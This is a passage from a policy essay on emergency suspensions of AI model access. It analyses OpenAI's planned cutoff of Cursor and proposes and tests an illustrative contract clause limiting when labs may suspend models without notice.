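A lab may also be too quick to cut off access when doing so suits its business. It might want to free up computers for a newer model, weaken a competitor or escape a bad contract, and customers would find it hard to dispute a claim that the model could cause mass casualties.

OpenAI's dispute over Cursor, a popular programming tool, shows how closely security concerns and commercial interests can mix. In August 2026 SpaceX completed its $60 billion purchase of Cursor. SpaceX had already absorbed Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, which competes with OpenAI. On 28 August OpenAI told SpaceX it intended to stop supplying models to Cursor on 12 November. OpenAI said in *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* (2026) that it could not be confident SpaceX would follow its terms, because Musk's companies had broken them before. It added that its forthcoming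 Astra model gave it "a new level of accountability" for how customers used its technology.

OpenAI gave 76 days' notice, which it said was the most its contract allowed. It relied on a right to cancel after a change of ownership and did not claim that Cursor's customers faced or posed a catastrophic danger.

Cursor co-founder Michael Truell replied that his company had trusted OpenAI to be "neutral infrastructure", according to The AI Downside's *OpenAI Is Cutting Cursor Off From Its Models* (2026). The site estimated that about a million people paid for Cursor. They could have kept using OpenAI's models in the tool through their own API accounts. IDC's *OpenAI’s Cursor Withdrawal Heats Up the Battle for Agentic Coding* (2026) argues that the decision made access to models "a competitive instrument" and strengthened Codex, OpenAI's own programming tool.

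The cutoff never took effect. OpenAI extended access when the November deadline arrived, and on 2 December it announced a new agreement with SpaceX. Reuters' *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models* reports that Cursor, now called Grok Build, will keep OpenAI's models and also get Astra, under stronger protections. Clubic's *OpenAI fait volte-face* notes that OpenAI has not explained why it changed its mind or given details of the protections. It also cites TechCrunch's guess that OpenAI wanted the revenue before going public.

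The reversal doesn't prove that OpenAI's concern was false, since the new terms may have dealt with it. But the case would not have qualified as an emergency. OpenAI identified no dangerous ability or failed safeguard, and the same models stayed on sale elsewhere. OpenAI also chose to give the longest notice it could, which a lab that feared a catastrophe would not do.

A reviewer can test for a pretext by asking whether the lab treats the same danger differently when action would cost it money. If the lab cuts off a competitor but keeps serving similar customers with the same model, it should have to explain the difference. The same test applies to a government that stops one company's model but leaves equally capable models available.

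### An illustrative clause

The following clause is an example for a contract between a lab and its customers. It is not taken from any lab's terms, and a lawyer would need to define several of its words.

1. The company may suspend a model without notice if specific evidence suggests that continued access could plausibly contribute to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage in a single incident. Notice or a lesser restriction must be likely to leave much of that danger in place.
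2. A suspension ends after 72 hours. The company may extend it by up to 14 days at a time if it has reproduced the dangerous behaviour or if independent experts think the danger is probably real.
3. The company suspends only the models, functions and customers that it needs to. If it cannot separate them at once, it may suspend more and narrow the suspension within 72 hours.
4. The company tells customers immediately that it has suspended the model and gives a general reason within 24 hours.
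5. An independent reviewer, whom the company has appointed in advance, sees the full evidence and judges the suspension and each extension within five days. If the reviewer disagrees, the company must restore access or compensate customers as it would for a breach of contract.
6. The company refunds the time lost and helps essential services move to a fallback. After 14 days, any customer may leave without penalty.
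7. The company may not use this clause to retire a model, settle a commercial dispute or secretly weaken a model's answers.

The time limits are judgment calls, and 72 hours may be too short to settle a hard question in biology. The fifth point never forces a lab to run a model it thinks is dangerous, but it does give the lab a strong reason not to ignore the reviewer.

### Applying the clause to Fable 5

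Suppose Anthropic had been deciding for itself on 12 June 2026. The officials' warning of a "national security threat" would not have counted as specific evidence, because they gave no details. The Amazon report was specific, but it described minor flaws that other models could also find. On a strict reading, it didn't suggest a catastrophe, so the clause would not have allowed even a short suspension.

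A more cautious reader could argue that the technique might have unlocked something worse, and that Anthropic needed time to find out. The clause would then have allowed a suspension until the evening of 15 June. To extend it, Anthropic would have needed evidence of a much more serious danger than anyone has made public. Customers would have got Fable 5 back about two weeks earlier than they did.

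This contract could not have overridden the government's order, but a statute could put similar limits on the government. Under such a statute, the Commerce Department would have had to show its evidence to a judge or an evaluator with a security clearance, who could have examined classified material in private. If the department had no convincing evidence, the order would have lapsed.

### A retirement like GPT-4o's

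A company that plans to retire a model because few people use it, or because a better one is available, does not meet the first condition and would have to give ordinary notice.

Unhealthy emotional reliance on GPT-4o, which OpenAI might cite instead, does not justify skipping notice. It can be serious, but it harms people one at a time, not in a single catastrophic incident. A sudden shutdown could also hurt the users who rely on the model most, so concern about dependence is a reason to plan the withdrawal carefully and offer support. If OpenAI found during the notice period that the model could also help someone make a weapon, it could suspend the model under the clause like any other.

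### The hidden research limit in Fable 5

Anthropic's secret limit on AI research would not qualify for the exception. Anthropic was unsure how serious the danger was and had no specific evidence of an imminent catastrophe. It also hid the limit from the people affected, which the fourth and seventh points forbid.

Anthropic also told Fortune (2026) that the limit would avoid "accelerating the actors most willing to violate these terms". A company may enforce its ban on building competing models, but it should do so under its ordinary terms. The visible version Anthropic introduced two days later would not need the emergency clause, because users could see the limit and choose another model.

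### When the danger is real

The clause also has to let a lab act quickly when it should, and the limits would not much delay a response to the broad cyber jailbreak described earlier. The lab could suspend the model the same evening. Because it has reproduced the behaviour, it could extend the suspension after 72 hours while it builds a better filter.

A single set of instructions for making a pathogen would be a harder case. After three days, the independent experts might put the chance that the instructions work at 30%. The clause would then end the suspension, because the danger is not "probably real". Yet a 30% chance of a working recipe for a pandemic could justify keeping the model off for much longer. The second point should therefore let the reviewer accept a lower probability when the possible harm is far above the minimum. The lab should still have to produce evidence about these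 particular instructions.
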